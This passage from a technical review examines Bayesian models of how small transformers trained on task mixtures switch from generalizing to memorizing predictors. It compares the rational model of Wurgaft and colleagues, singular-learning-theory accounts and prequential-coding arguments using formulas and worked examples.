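Wurgaft and colleagues also tried removing the parameters, and the fit got worse each time. Without β, every bit of complexity counts in full, and the penalty becomes much too large. In the earlier example, it rises from 69 to about 20,800. A larger γ could offset its size, but the log odds would then be the difference between two huge numbers, and a tiny imbalance between them would put almost all the weight on M or almost none. If α were 0.5, the weight on M would rise from under 1% to over 99% while the number of training steps grew by only 0.1%, which is far more abrupt than the change in real networks.

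Without α, every training step adds the same amount of evidence, and memorization advances too fast. Removing α from the earlier illustration, and rescaling γ to keep the crossover at 40,000 steps, would make the switch take place between 30,000 and 50,000 steps instead of between 22,500 and 62,500.

These comparisons leave open whether a different formula would fit equally well. For example, a logistic curve in log N and log D also has three fitted numbers and draws a straight boundary on logarithmic axes, but it has no terms for loss or complexity. Wurgaft and colleagues don't report comparing their model with such a curve. If the curve matched their model's accuracy, the fit would support the location of the boundary but not their explanation of it.

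### How demanding the test is

The held-out cells lie on the same grid as the fitted ones. A network usually changes little from one recorded step to the next, so a held-out cell may have fitted cells just before and after it in the same training run. The paper doesn't explain how the 20% was chosen. If the cells were chosen at random, predicting them mostly means interpolating between fitted cells. It would be harder to predict every network trained on more than 1,000 tasks from those trained on fewer, or the second half of training from the first.

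Each map also has its own α, β and γ, so the averages don't show whether values fitted to one size of network would work for another. The fitted β does fall exponentially as the feed-forward layers get wider, so one could use that curve to estimate β for an untested width.

The model also doesn't cover the earliest part of training, when no blend of M and G comes close to the network's outputs. Wurgaft and colleagues apply it once the mismatch is above its minimum by no more than 20% of the range between the smallest and largest mismatch. For regression they use 10%, because the looser limit included too much of the early phase. This limit selects the period in which a blend of M and G works well, so a good fit there can't establish that two predictors are enough.

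Most of the remaining cells are close to pure M or pure G, and any model that puts the boundary in the right place will get them right. Suppose 45 of a map's 100 cells have a relative distance of 0, 45 have a relative distance of 1, and the other 10 are spread evenly in between. A model that jumped from 0 to 1 in the middle of those 10 cells would have a correlation of 0.98 with the relative distances, and one that jumped at the edge of them would have a correlation of 0.94. Correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 therefore locate the boundary quite precisely, but they hardly test the gradual change that the formula predicts across it.

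Some individual training runs depart from the formula, under which the weight on M should keep rising until it reaches 1. With a constant learning rate, which sets the size of each update, the weight levelled off below 1 in some networks, most clearly in one trained on 256 tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues suspected that the constant rate was the cause, and when they lowered it gradually, some runs followed the predicted curve more closely. This fix didn't always work. In regression, it worked when the learning rate was built up over the first 500 steps but not over the first 5,000, and with longer training the weight could level off early again.

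The largest gap is that all the accuracy figures come from the training tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues call extending the work to new tasks an important next step. They had already run their networks on 500 sequences from unseen tasks to document transience, so they could compare the model's predictions with the networks' outputs on such tasks without training new networks. The comparison would also help show whether the weights are fixed, as in their formula, or change with the context.

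### Could a Bayesian model fit anything?

Psychologists have argued for years about what a good Bayesian fit proves. In *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, Bowers and Davis (2012) objected that modellers can adjust the prior, the likelihood or the utility function (which scores how good each outcome is) until the model matches the data. If people had behaved differently, they argued, another Bayesian model would have made that behaviour look optimal too. They also complained that modellers rarely compare their theories with non-Bayesian ones, which often make similar predictions.

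A year earlier, Jones and Love had criticized what they called Bayesian Fundamentalism. Chater, Goodman and colleagues (2011) replied in *The imaginary fundamentalists* that no such school existed, and that Bayesian researchers do study algorithms and compare models.

Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) replied to Bowers and Davis in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*. They distinguish between a framework, which is a set of tools for building models, and a model of one phenomenon. An experiment can refute a model, while a framework lasts as long as it keeps producing useful models. They deny that Bayesian models are unusually flexible, because people who model the mind with neural networks also choose the architecture, learning algorithm and training data, and those choices are harder to see than an explicit prior. They think all modellers should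 keep their assumptions plausible and test new predictions. As an example of a well-constrained model, they cite one by Griffiths and Tenenbaum, who estimated the prior distributions from data instead of adjusting them to fit people's answers.

The rational model of transformers has less room for adjustment than most models of human behaviour. The experimenters wrote the process that generates the data, so they can calculate M and G exactly, and the training loss defines what counts as a good prediction. A psychologist has to make assumptions about all of these. The parameters α, β and γ also can't produce every possible map. As long as α is below 1 and γ is positive, the weight on M can only rise during training. If networks had gone back from M to G, or had memorized sooner when they had more tasks, no values of the three parameters would have fit the results.

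The objection is stronger against the prior. Griffiths and Tenenbaum estimated their priors separately, but Wurgaft and colleagues fitted β to the same behaviour that the prior is supposed to explain. They also chose M and G as the hypotheses after seeing that networks behaved like them. In three of the classification maps, they had to multiply the estimated size of G's code by five to get a good fit. Bowers and Davis complained about this kind of adjustment, although it affects only 3 of the 72 maps.

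The complaint about missing comparisons also applies in part. Griffiths and colleagues argue that a model of what a system achieves doesn't compete with a model of its mechanism, just as aerodynamics doesn't compete with the anatomy of wings as an explanation of flight. But they accept that such a model should be compared with others of the same kind. The nearest is the Bayesian account by Carroll and colleagues. According to Wurgaft and colleagues, that account yields only qualitative predictions, because its measure of complexity can't be calculated directly for M and G. New predictions are therefore the best safeguard against the possibility that the rational model fits well only because it is flexible, and it makes several, mainly about timing.

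Even a perfect fit would not show that a network performs Bayesian calculations as it trains. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) argues that a trained language model can approximate a Bayesian learner's predictions even if its training was not Bayesian updating over the weights.

### Evidence from language models

Researchers can't calculate M for a large language model without a list of its training tasks, so they have instead tested whether language models predict like a Bayesian learner of some kind.

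Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a formula for how a model's accuracy improves with more examples in the prompt. On GPT-2 models of several sizes, the formula fit as well as existing ones, and some of its terms represent clear quantities, such as the prior probability of a task. But an equally good fit doesn't favour the Bayesian account over the others. It also doesn't distinguish M from G, since both are Bayesian.

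In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) prompted six open language models with sequences from 40 hidden Markov models, processes that move at random between unseen states and emit tokens along the way. An ideal predictor would keep track of the probability of each hidden state, given the tokens so far. The researchers could recover these probabilities from the language models' internal activity with a linear formula, whose R² at the best layer was between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the process and the language model. This suggests that the networks work out an unfamiliar process from the prompt and then predict in a nearly Bayesian way. It doesn't show which prior they use, and the prior is what distinguishes M from G.

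Ozelim and Zenil (2026) report a less favourable result in *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*. They took a minimal programming language with five distinct instructions and listed all 86 million valid programs up to 13 instructions long. They gave shorter programs a higher prior probability. In the basic version, each extra instruction halved this probability. This let them calculate exactly what a Bayesian learner with the same prior should predict after seeing part of a program's behaviour. In one task, the language model saw examples of a hidden program's inputs and outputs and had to predict the output for a new input. In another, it predicted a program's output one symbol at a time.

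The 105 configurations tested included models from 0.8 billion to 675 billion parameters, as well as frontier systems. The best configuration answered 92% of queries correctly. But in 45 of the 46 cases where the model's probabilities were available, they were further from the Bayesian reference than those of a predictor that chose at random between 0, 1 and stopping. Larger models were more accurate but no closer to the reference.

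The prompts specified neither the programming language nor the prior, and Ozelim and Zenil warn that the gap combines poor updating with different assumptions about which programs are likely. The result therefore doesn't show that language models reason badly. It is evidence against one specific simplicity prior over the programs that could have generated a prompt. The rational model's prior is over the predictors that a network might acquire in training, so the study doesn't bear directly on the choice between M and G.

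*What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) does bear on that choice, but it uses small transformers and artificial tasks. It starts from a weakness in comparisons like relative distance, which is that two networks could make the same prediction from very different posteriors. With balls and urns, the probability that the next ball is red depends only on the average share of red across the urns, weighted by the posterior. A posterior concentrated on an urn that is half red gives red a probability of 0.50, and so does one split evenly between urns that are 80% and 20% red.

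Their method, predictive Monte Carlo, recovers the posterior from sequences that the network generates. The network receives a prompt and extends it one token at a time by sampling from its own predictions. The proportions of the ball types in the completed sequence are one sample from the network's implied posterior over urns, and many repetitions build up the whole distribution. An empty prompt gives the implied prior. In a check with a prompt of 5 ones and 27 zeros, the samples closely followed the exact posterior, whose mean is 0.18.

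With M, this method's samples should cluster around the D stored urns, while with G they should spread smoothly over all possible proportions. Aswadi and colleagues applied the method to urns, regression and Markov chains, in which each token depends on the one before. They still found both the task-diversity threshold and transience. The switch between strategies is therefore not just an artefact of comparing predictions, which supports the rational model's choice of M and G as hypotheses. However, recovering a network's prior doesn't test whether the weight between M and G follows the model's formula.

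## How long does generalization last before memorization takes over?

The rational model predicts when a network will switch from the generalizing predictor (G) to the memorizing predictor (M). Setting the log posterior odds, η, to zero and solving for the number of training steps gives the crossover time, when the two predictors have equal weight:

$$N^* = \left[\frac{\ln 2\,\bigl(K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta}\bigr)}{\gamma\,\Delta L(D)}\right]^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

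The numerator is the complexity penalty. In the denominator, ΔL is how much lower M's average loss is on the training tasks, and γ weights the evidence. The exponent depends on α, which controls how much the evidence from each step shrinks as training goes on.

### Why twice as many tasks can take eight times as long

Wurgaft and colleagues predict that N* grows more than proportionally with D, so the network needs more training sequences per task when there are more tasks. Adding tasks gives M a longer list to store, which raises the penalty. It also makes M and G more alike on the training tasks, which shrinks ΔL. Both changes increase the fraction in the brackets, and the exponent, which is greater than 1 when α is between 0 and 1, magnifies the increase.

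To illustrate with invented numbers, let α be 0.5, γ be 1, the penalty be 10 and ΔL be 0.02. The fraction is 10/0.02 = 500, and the exponent is 2, so N* is 250,000 steps. Now suppose that doubling the number of tasks raises the penalty to 14 and halves ΔL to 0.01. The fraction becomes 1,400 and N* becomes 1.96 million steps, almost eight times as many. The model therefore sees nearly four times as many sequences per task before memorization takes over.

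| Training steps | Weight on M, original tasks | Weight on M, twice as many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 62,500 | 0.007 | 0.00001 |
| 250,000 | 0.5 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.99995 | 0.018 |
| 1,960,000 | more than 0.99999 | 0.5 |
| 4,000,000 | more than 0.99999 | 0.998 |

If both runs stopped at a million steps, the first network would have memorized its tasks. The second would be about halfway to its crossover, so it would still seem to generalize reliably.

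The result is very sensitive to α. With α at 0.5, raising the fraction from 500 to 1,400 multiplies N* by 7.8. With α at 0.9, the exponent is 10 and the same change multiplies N* by about 30,000. Small errors in the fitted α can therefore produce large errors in the predicted time, especially for values of D outside the fitted range.

Under the equation, N* grows faster than D only if the ratio of the penalty to ΔL grows faster than D<sup>1−α</sup>. When D is large, the list of tasks makes up most of M's complexity, and the penalty grows roughly as D<sup>β</sup>. If β were 0.3, α were 0.5 and ΔL stayed constant, N* would grow only as D<sup>0.6</sup>. The super-linear prediction therefore depends on the fitted parameters and on how fast ΔL falls.

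### Three predictions and their tests

Wurgaft and colleagues tested three predictions about timing on balls and urns, with 8 ball types and 128 draws per sequence. The first is that the weight on M follows a sigmoid curve when plotted against N<sup>1−α</sup>. They took α from the rational model and fitted a curve to the relative distance in each training run:

$$d_{\text{rel}}(N) = \frac{a}{1 + \exp\bigl(-b\,(N^{1-\alpha} - N_0)\bigr)}$$

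The curves fit closely, but a, b and N<sub>0</sub> were fitted separately for each run. The rational model requires a, the level where the curve flattens out, to be 1, b to be γΔL, and N<sub>0</sub> to be the crossover time raised to the power 1 − α. The close fits support the sigmoid shape, but they don't show that the parameters have these values. The fitted a often differed from 1.

They also describe the growth towards M as sub-linear in N. The evidence does grow sub-linearly, but the weight on M sometimes grows faster than N. In the first column of the table above, quadrupling the steps from 62,500 to 250,000 multiplies the weight on M by about 75.

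The second prediction is that behaviour changes fastest near the boundary where η is zero. The researchers calculated the second derivative of the relative distance, which measures how sharply the curve bends, and found that it was largest around the boundary. But they calculated it from the fitted sigmoids. Every sigmoid is steepest at its midpoint and bends most sharply on either side, so the result is informative only in showing that the bends lie along the predicted boundary.

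Even a fast change can take many steps. In the first example, the weight on M rises from 1% to 99% between about 73,000 and 533,000 steps. With twice as many tasks, the same rise runs from about 0.9 million to 3.5 million steps. This second rise takes more steps but is more abrupt relative to N*.

The third prediction, that N* grows super-linearly, took much longer runs to test. Wurgaft and colleagues trained networks on up to 128 urns for 100,000 steps, then one on 256 urns for 2 million steps and one on 512 urns for 10 million. They recorded the crossover time, when the relative distance reached 0.5, and excluded the earliest phase of training, where the model doesn't apply. The crossover times grew faster than D and mostly followed the predicted curve, but the last two came later than predicted. These delays make the growth even steeper, which supports the prediction of super-linear growth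 but counts against the formula's exact values.

The learning rate schedule makes this trend harder to interpret. In these runs, the learning rate fell in proportion to the inverse square root of the step number, so the sum of the learning rates over all steps was only about 10 times as large at 10 million steps as at 100,000. If progress towards M depends on this sum, the number of steps needed grows as the square of the progress needed. If the sum had to grow in proportion to D, N* would then grow as D². The fitted α could absorb this effect, but some of the super-linear growth may come from the schedule rather than from the trade-off between loss and complexity.

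### Data, steps and the choice of tasks

A shortage of data can't explain the long delay. Cagnetta and Christensen calculated how much data an ideal Bayesian learner needs to specialize on the same urn task, without fitting any parameters. To learn D urns with m ball types, it has to estimate D(m − 1) free proportions. Its average excess loss over M is approximately

$$\frac{D(m-1)}{2 \times \text{number of training draws}}$$

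The data needed to reach a given excess loss is therefore proportional to D. Transformers trained on fixed collections of sequences followed the same scaling. The amount of data needed to learn G did not depend on D, so the range of dataset sizes over which the network generalizes grows linearly with the number of urns.

The linear and super-linear results are compatible because Cagnetta and Christensen count training sequences, while Wurgaft and colleagues count updates on fresh data. With 512 urns and 8 ball types, there are 3,584 free proportions to learn. Each of Wurgaft and colleagues' batches contained 64 sequences of 128 draws, or 8,192 draws. By the linear formula, an ideal learner would be close to M after a few dozen batches, but the network needed so many that the researchers allowed 10 million steps. Almost all of the delay therefore comes from how slowly the network learns from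 its data, which the rational model represents with γ and α but doesn't explain.

The delay also depends on which tasks are in the training set. Turnbull and Simon trained 12-layer transformers on sets of 256 regression vectors. The sets had the same mean and covariance but differed in a fourth-order statistic related to how heavy the distribution's tails are. The network trained on an ordinary random set began memorizing first. Cutting the statistic to 30% of its usual size delayed memorization, and a network trained on a set without it generalized for the whole run.

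M had to store the same number of vectors for each of these sets, so the rational model could explain the longer delay only if M had a smaller advantage in loss on the altered sets. A formula for N* that used only the number of tasks would miss this effect.

### Is generalization ever permanent?

Raventós and colleagues tested whether networks above their task-diversity threshold generalized only because training had stopped too soon. They extended training of their 4-layer network, whose threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, from 500,000 to 2 million steps with batches of 512 sequences. The threshold did not change. With fewer tasks than the threshold, the network's distance from ridge regression, which is G in this setting, fell to a minimum and then rose. With more tasks, the distance fell throughout training, much as it did for a network that saw a new task in every sequence.

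They also measured when the network was closest to ridge regression. This turning point is where the network starts moving away from G, whereas N* is the point halfway to M. For up to 1,024 tasks, the turning point grew as about D<sup>0.47</sup>, so quadrupling the number of tasks roughly doubled it. Beyond 1,024 tasks, this scaling no longer held, and the distance to ridge regression was still falling when training ended. Raventós and colleagues took this as a sign that learning works differently above the threshold.

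In another experiment, the researchers averaged the weights of a network trained on D tasks with those of a network trained on unlimited tasks, then measured the loss of the averaged network. When D was below about 8,000, the averaged network did much worse than the two originals. At higher D it did almost as well, which suggests that both networks had learned similar solutions.

Wurgaft and colleagues reject the conclusion that such networks generalize permanently. In their regression runs, networks trained on 256 and 512 tasks still behaved mostly like G after 100,000 steps. Their distances from G and M were both still falling, but the distance from M was falling faster, so the relative distance kept rising towards M.

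A network can move closer to both predictors at once because its outputs don't lie exactly on the line between them. If p is the relative distance before any clipping and E<sub>min</sub> is again the error of the best possible blend, the mean squared differences are

$$d(h,G) = E_{\min} + p^2\,d(M,G), \qquad d(h,M) = E_{\min} + (1-p)^2\,d(M,G)$$

Suppose d(M, G) is 1. Early in training, E<sub>min</sub> is 0.30 and p is 0.10, so the network is 0.31 from G and 1.11 from M. Later, E<sub>min</sub> is 0.10 and p is 0.25, so the network is 0.16 from G and 0.66 from M. It has moved closer to both, mostly because it makes fewer errors that neither M nor G would make, while its balance between the two has shifted towards M.

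The two groups' measurements are therefore compatible. A falling distance from G doesn't show that a network will stay close to G, which weakens the main evidence for a permanent threshold. A pure blend of M and G would move away from G from the first step, so the turning point that Raventós and colleagues measured depends on errors that the rational model leaves out.

The claim that all these networks will eventually memorize is an extrapolation. In Wurgaft and colleagues' regression runs, the network trained on 64 tasks turned away from G. For 256 and 512 tasks, they infer from the rising relative distance that a turn is likely, though it may take very long training. Both values of D are far below the thresholds that Raventós and colleagues found, roughly 3,000 tasks for the small network and 23,000 for the main one, so Raventós and colleagues would also expect memorization.

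The comparison isn't exact, because the two groups used different networks and Wurgaft and colleagues used an eighth of the noise variance. Their regression runs also covered only 12.8 million sequences, compared with about a billion in the longest runs of Raventós and colleagues. The best direct evidence for late memorization comes from the long urn runs, in which the networks trained on 256 and 512 urns did switch from generalizing to memorizing, but it doesn't extend beyond 512 urns.

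Raventós and colleagues acknowledge a different weakness in their longest runs. The learning rate rose for the first 250,000 steps and then fell steadily to zero at 2 million. A network moving slowly towards M would have stopped because its updates had become too small, even if it had not reached a stable solution.

In the rational model, N* is finite for every finite D, as long as M has the lower loss and α is below 1. Wurgaft and colleagues note that N* could approach infinity as ΔL approaches zero, so that generalization would persist however long training lasted. With a finite set of tasks, though, ΔL is tiny but not zero, so the formula gives a very long but finite delay. Cagnetta and Christensen also call transience "inevitable" as the dataset grows, unless regularization or a limit on parameters or training keeps the network near G. These exceptions matter because every real network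 has limited parameters and training.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* reports instead that the time to memorize seems to diverge at a finite number of tasks. The rational model could produce such a threshold only if the evidence for M had an upper limit. For example, if each update added evidence in proportion to 1/n², the total would never exceed 1.65 times the first update's evidence. The transformer would then never memorize if M's penalty were above that limit. The dispute therefore depends on whether the evidence grows without limit, which is difficult to establish from a run of any fixed length.

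### Networks that stop before M

Some networks level off before they reach M when the learning rate is constant, which the rational model can't reproduce while α is below 1. Wurgaft and colleagues suspected the constant rate because of a 1984 result by Stuart and Donald Geman about a random search method whose "temperature" controls how readily it accepts worse solutions. Lowering the temperature very slowly makes the search much more likely to end at the best solution. Wurgaft and colleagues suggest, in what they call a very rough analogy, that a network may need a falling learning rate to reach M. A constant rate might keep the weights moving too much to settle on the precise values M requires.

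Gradually lowering the learning rate, or annealing, helped only some networks. In regression, it worked with a warm-up (the initial period when the rate rises) of 500 steps but not with one of 5,000. The length of the warm-up would make no difference to an ideal Bayesian learner. Both regression networks had the same kind of data and the same two predictors to choose between, and 5,000 steps is only 5% of a typical run of 100,000. Since γ depends on the training settings, different values of γ could explain a difference in when the networks cross over, but they can't explain why one network stops.

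A rational analysis could add the optimizer's limits to its constraints, for example by giving each network a maximum weight on M. But unless researchers could calculate that maximum in advance, it would only describe the plateaus after the fact. The sensitivity to warm-up is only a small problem for the model's account of which way networks move and roughly when they cross over, but it weakens the argument that they must all memorize in the end. A rising relative distance may level off before it reaches M, or even before the halfway point.

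Following the Bayesian path more closely can also have drawbacks. In these experiments, annealing made networks memorize sooner and so lose the ability to handle new tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that annealing may be more useful in realistic training, where a network may need to overcome a bias toward simple solutions to learn a complex one that works better.

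## What counts as the complexity of a strategy?

The delay before memorization depends on how much more complex the memorizing predictor (M) is than the generalizing predictor (G). The rational model measures complexity by the length of a computer program, although a transformer doesn't run programs of that kind. Carroll and colleagues instead measure how precisely a network's weights must be set, which leads to a different prediction of when memorization takes over.

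### Program length and file size

A predictor's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that implements it, and no general method can calculate it. Proving that a program is the shortest would require knowing what every shorter program does, but some of those run forever, and there is no general way to tell which. Compression gives an upper limit on the complexity, because a compressed file and its decompressor together form a program that reproduces the original.

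Wurgaft and colleagues take the Python source code for each predictor, remove comments and extra whitespace, and add any tables of numbers the code needs. They store the tables as differences between successive numbers, which saves space when neighbouring numbers are similar. They then compress the bundle with four standard programs (lzma, bzip2, brotli and zstd) and use the smallest compressed size, in bits, as the estimate of K.

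Only M's bundle includes a table of the D tasks, so only K<sub>M</sub> grows with D. If each number takes 32 bits, an urn with 8 ball types takes 256 bits. The table then grows from about 1,000 bits for 4 urns to about a million for 4,096. Compression hardly shrinks the table, because the numbers are random.

The table's entries are only pseudo-random. A computer generated them from a starting number called a seed, so a short program containing the generator and the seed could print the whole table. M's true Kolmogorov complexity therefore barely grows with D. The compressors can't discover the seed, and presumably a transformer can't either, so the crude estimate is more useful here than the exact quantity would be. The theory of Kolmogorov complexity therefore gives the rational model's prior less support than a reader might assume from the notation.

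Wurgaft and colleagues leave out PyTorch, the software library that both predictors use, because it would add the same large constant to both sizes. That constant cancels only if β, the power to which the model raises each complexity, is 1. In the earlier example, with sizes of 10,000 and 40,000 bits and β at 0.5, the penalty was 69. Adding a million bits to both sizes would cut it to about 10. Refitting the parameters could make up for some of the change, but the fitted β depends on what the researchers choose to count.

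### Where code length fails

Code length gave poor predictions in three classification conditions, all with 16-dimensional items. When there were few item-label pairs to learn, the memorizing strategy (M) and the generalizing strategy (G) had almost the same loss, and their bundles compressed to about the same size. The rational model therefore predicted little preference for either, but the trained networks were very close to M.

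Multiplying the size of G's code by five, the correction mentioned earlier, made the model fit well, although it still gave M too little weight at some low values of D. The correction makes G the more complex predictor when D is small, so the penalty changes sign and favours M from the start.

A strategy that takes little code to write may still be hard for a transformer to learn. In Python, a single line can compare the query with every item in the context. A transformer has to learn attention patterns that find the matching item and carry its label to the end of the sequence. Memorizing four labels may be much easier, since the network only has to assign a label to each region of the input space. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that some basic operations may be easier for a transformer than others. They assume a simple link between the length of a program and how difficult it is for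 a transformer to implement, and they call this assumption a crucial limitation.

The number five doesn't measure how hard copying is. G performs the same operation on 8-dimensional items, but there they did not adjust its size. A measure of difficulty would have to work in both cases, and researchers would have to choose it before seeing how the networks behaved.

The effect of network size raises a similar problem. The fitted β falls as the feed-forward layers widen from 32 to 256 to 512 units, and even a small fall matters. In the example above, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 would cut the penalty from 69 to 20 and, with α at 0.5, make the crossover come about 11 times sooner.

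Wurgaft and colleagues read this as a weaker complexity penalty, but a wider network might also learn more from each training step, which would raise γ, the weight on the evidence, and also make the crossover happen earlier. The two explanations would change the boundary differently, because a larger γ speeds up memorization by the same factor at every D, while a smaller β speeds it up most when M's table is large. Since they refit all three parameters at each width, the fall in β supports their reading only to the extent that the fit can separate these effects.

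### How precisely the weights must be set

Carroll and colleagues use singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models, including neural networks, in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. The theory measures the complexity of a solution by how much the weights can vary around it without increasing the loss.

Suppose a network's weights are at a local minimum of the loss. Some small changes to them raise the loss and others make no difference. The volume of nearby settings whose loss is within a small amount ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as ε<sup>λ</sup> as ε shrinks, where λ (lambda) is the local learning coefficient. A high λ means that the weights must be finely tuned to keep the loss low.

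For a single weight w whose loss is w², the loss is below ε when w is between −√ε and √ε, so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the range is wider and λ is 1/4. If w has no effect, λ is 0. In an ordinary statistical model, where all k parameters matter, λ is k/2, so λ works like a count of the parameters in use.

After n samples, a Bayesian learner can distinguish differences in average loss of about 1/n. The volume of weights that are still good enough is therefore about n<sup>−λ</sup>, and its negative logarithm is λ log n. Adding the total loss on the data gives the free energy of a solution:

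$$F_n \approx nL + \lambda \log n$$

The solution with the lowest free energy has the highest posterior probability. The formula leaves out smaller terms, including the effect of the prior. If λ<sub>M</sub> and λ<sub>G</sub> are the coefficients of networks that implement M and G, the log posterior odds are

$$\log\frac{P(M)}{P(G)} \approx n\,\Delta L - (\lambda_M - \lambda_G)\log n$$

where ΔL is again the amount by which M's average loss is lower.

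Carroll and colleagues expect three patterns. With few tasks, M has a lower loss and a lower λ than G, so the network should learn M directly. With more tasks, M still has the lower loss but needs more finely tuned weights, so the network should learn G first and then switch to M. With very many tasks, the loss difference ΔL is so small and λ<sub>M</sub> so large that the network should still be using G when training stops. The first pattern fits the classification networks that led Wurgaft and colleagues to make their correction, where M seemed to be the simpler predictor when D was low.

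### Carroll and colleagues' experiment

To test these expectations, Carroll and colleagues trained 2-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters on regression with 8-dimensional vectors. The networks covered 23 values of D from 1 to 32,768, and one additional network received a new task in every sequence. All the networks started from the same weights, and each trained for 150,000 steps on about 154 million sequences. Each larger set of tasks contained the smaller ones.

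All the finite sets shared one task, so the researchers could compare every network on the same 512 sequences from it. They treated the 8,192 predictions a network made on these sequences at one moment in training as a single point, and a training run as a path. Principal component analysis of all the paths together produced the map described earlier, where the paths for intermediate D bend towards G before reaching M. The third, fourth and fifth examples in a sequence contributed most to the direction that separates M from G, because the two predictors differ most there.

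Maps like this are easy to misread because principal component analysis can produce smooth curves with turning points even from a random walk. Carroll and colleagues trust the bends because they coincide with turning points in the networks' loss on new tasks.

The networks ended at M with up to 128 tasks, between M and G with 182 or 256, and at G with 362 or more. The loss on new tasks reached its minimum after 2,570 steps with 16 tasks and 14,700 steps with 128, so eight times as many tasks took less than six times as many steps. But the learning rate rose steadily from zero throughout this period. The sum of the learning rates up to the minimum, which may be a better measure of progress, was about 33 times as large with 128 tasks as with 16.

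The researchers then estimated λ. The coefficient depends on the architecture, so they couldn't calculate it from the formulas for M and G. They used the fully trained networks instead, taking those with few tasks to represent M and those with many to represent G. Starting from a network's final weights **w**\*, they let the weights wander under noisy updates that favoured low loss and pulled them back towards the start. The estimate is proportional to the average rise in loss:

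$$\hat\lambda = c\,\bigl(\text{average of } L(\mathbf{w}) - L(\mathbf{w}^*)\bigr)$$

Here c, set to 30, determines how strongly the updates push the weights toward low loss. If the weights can move in many directions without raising the loss much, the estimate is low.

For networks that had learned M, the estimate rose with D and passed the value for G at about the number of tasks where transience begins, as the theory requires. But above 32 tasks the estimate unexpectedly stopped rising, and Carroll and colleagues suspect that these networks had learned M only incompletely. If the plateau is real, the longer delays beyond 32 tasks must come from the shrinking difference in loss alone.

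The measurements are also weakest for the smallest and largest numbers of tasks. For some networks trained on few tasks, the wandering weights had not fully settled when the researchers recorded the loss. Networks trained on 362 or more tasks never reached M, so the researchers had no M solution to measure at the values of D where the theory has to explain why G lasts.

Carroll and colleagues also estimated λ during training. At some intermediate values of D, the estimate jumped around when the loss on new tasks was lowest, as expected if a more complex solution was replacing G. At higher values of D, the jump was small or missing. The estimate also fell late in training in all the networks, which could have hidden a jump.

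### Two penalties and two timetables

Both accounts make memorization wait until the evidence outweighs a penalty, but they calculate the two sides differently. Wurgaft and colleagues compare a fixed penalty with evidence that grows as N<sup>1−α</sup>. For Carroll and colleagues, the evidence grows in proportion to n and the penalty grows as log n, so M takes over once

$$\frac{n}{\log n} > \frac{\lambda_M - \lambda_G}{\Delta L}$$

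The growing penalty can be interpreted as reflecting the number of digits needed to specify the weights. To use a weight well after n samples, a learner has to set it to within about 1/√n, which takes more digits as n grows. With the compressed table, by contrast, M's complexity includes the same number of digits throughout training, whether or not they affect its predictions.

The table below shows how much later the crossover comes as the ratio of the penalty to ΔL increases. For the fixed penalty, α is 0.5. For the growing penalty, the ratio on the right of the inequality starts at 1,000, which puts the crossover at about 9,100 samples.

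| Increase in the ratio | Delay with a fixed penalty | Delay with a log n penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 times as long | 2.2 times as long |
| 4 times | 16 times as long | 4.7 times as long |
| 10 times | 100 times as long | 12.8 times as long |

Most of the difference comes from α. A learner that used every sample fully would have an α of 0, and with a fixed penalty, its delay would grow in exact proportion to the ratio. The logarithm adds little and would be hard to detect in a real training run, because log N increases by only two-thirds between 1,000 and 100,000 steps, and small changes in the fitted α and γ could have the same effect.

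The accounts also differ before the crossover. In the rational model, G's advantage shrinks from the first step. With a log n penalty, it first grows, until about 1,000 samples in this example, and then shrinks. Real networks approach G before they leave it, but they are still learning to predict at all during that time, so this doesn't show which formula is right. The free energy formula is reliable only for large n.

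Carroll and colleagues don't specify how many training steps correspond to one sample, so their account predicts the order of events but not when they happen in training. Wurgaft and colleagues do predict when, but they use a measure of complexity that doesn't depend on the network. A combined model would need a value of λ for M at each D, measured separately from the training runs whose timing the model is meant to explain.

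### The complexity of what the network infers

A third approach seems to derive a preference for simplicity from the training objective alone. Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, start from prequential coding, a way to compress a sequence by predicting it one item at a time. An item to which the predictor gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so good predictions make a short code. The total cost of a sequence is

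$$\sum_{i} -\log_2 p(\text{item}_i \mid \text{earlier items})$$

This is the loss that next-token training minimizes, apart from the base of the logarithm. A predictor that needs few examples to find the right rule has a short code, and simple rules generally take fewer examples to find. Elmoznino and colleagues therefore argue that next-token training teaches a network to infer rules that are both accurate and simple.

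Their main experiment compared two training objectives for the same kind of transformer. One network was trained to predict the answer to a new question, and the other to predict the answer to a question already in its context, which rewards fitting data it has already seen. They tested both on linear regression, sums of sine waves and a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind. The first network made better predictions on unseen tasks when contexts were short, but the two were equally good when contexts were long. The theory predicts this because more data makes overfitting less likely.

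This argument concerns the complexity of the rule that the network infers from its context, such as one urn's proportions, while the rational model concerns the complexity of the inference method, M or G. The difference matters in the urn example. For three reds followed by a blue, G gives the successive draws probabilities of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 1/5, which multiply to 0.05, for a code length of 4.32 bits. M gives the whole sequence a probability of 0.0544, the average over its two urns, and takes 4.20 bits. Over all the training tasks, M always has the shorter code on average, so the objective favours M and can't explain why G appears first.

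A complete code would also have to describe the predictor. Elmoznino and colleagues include the length of this description in their bound on the total length, but the training loss leaves it out. They rely on training across many tasks to keep the network from memorizing a single dataset, and suggest that future methods might minimize the complexity of the learner itself. If we add the predictor's length K to the length of its code for the training data, and compare the totals for M and G, we get the rational model's equation for an ideal learner, with α = 0 and β = 1. Next-token training therefore doesn't minimize K, the term that would favour G.

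### Do networks really prefer simple functions?

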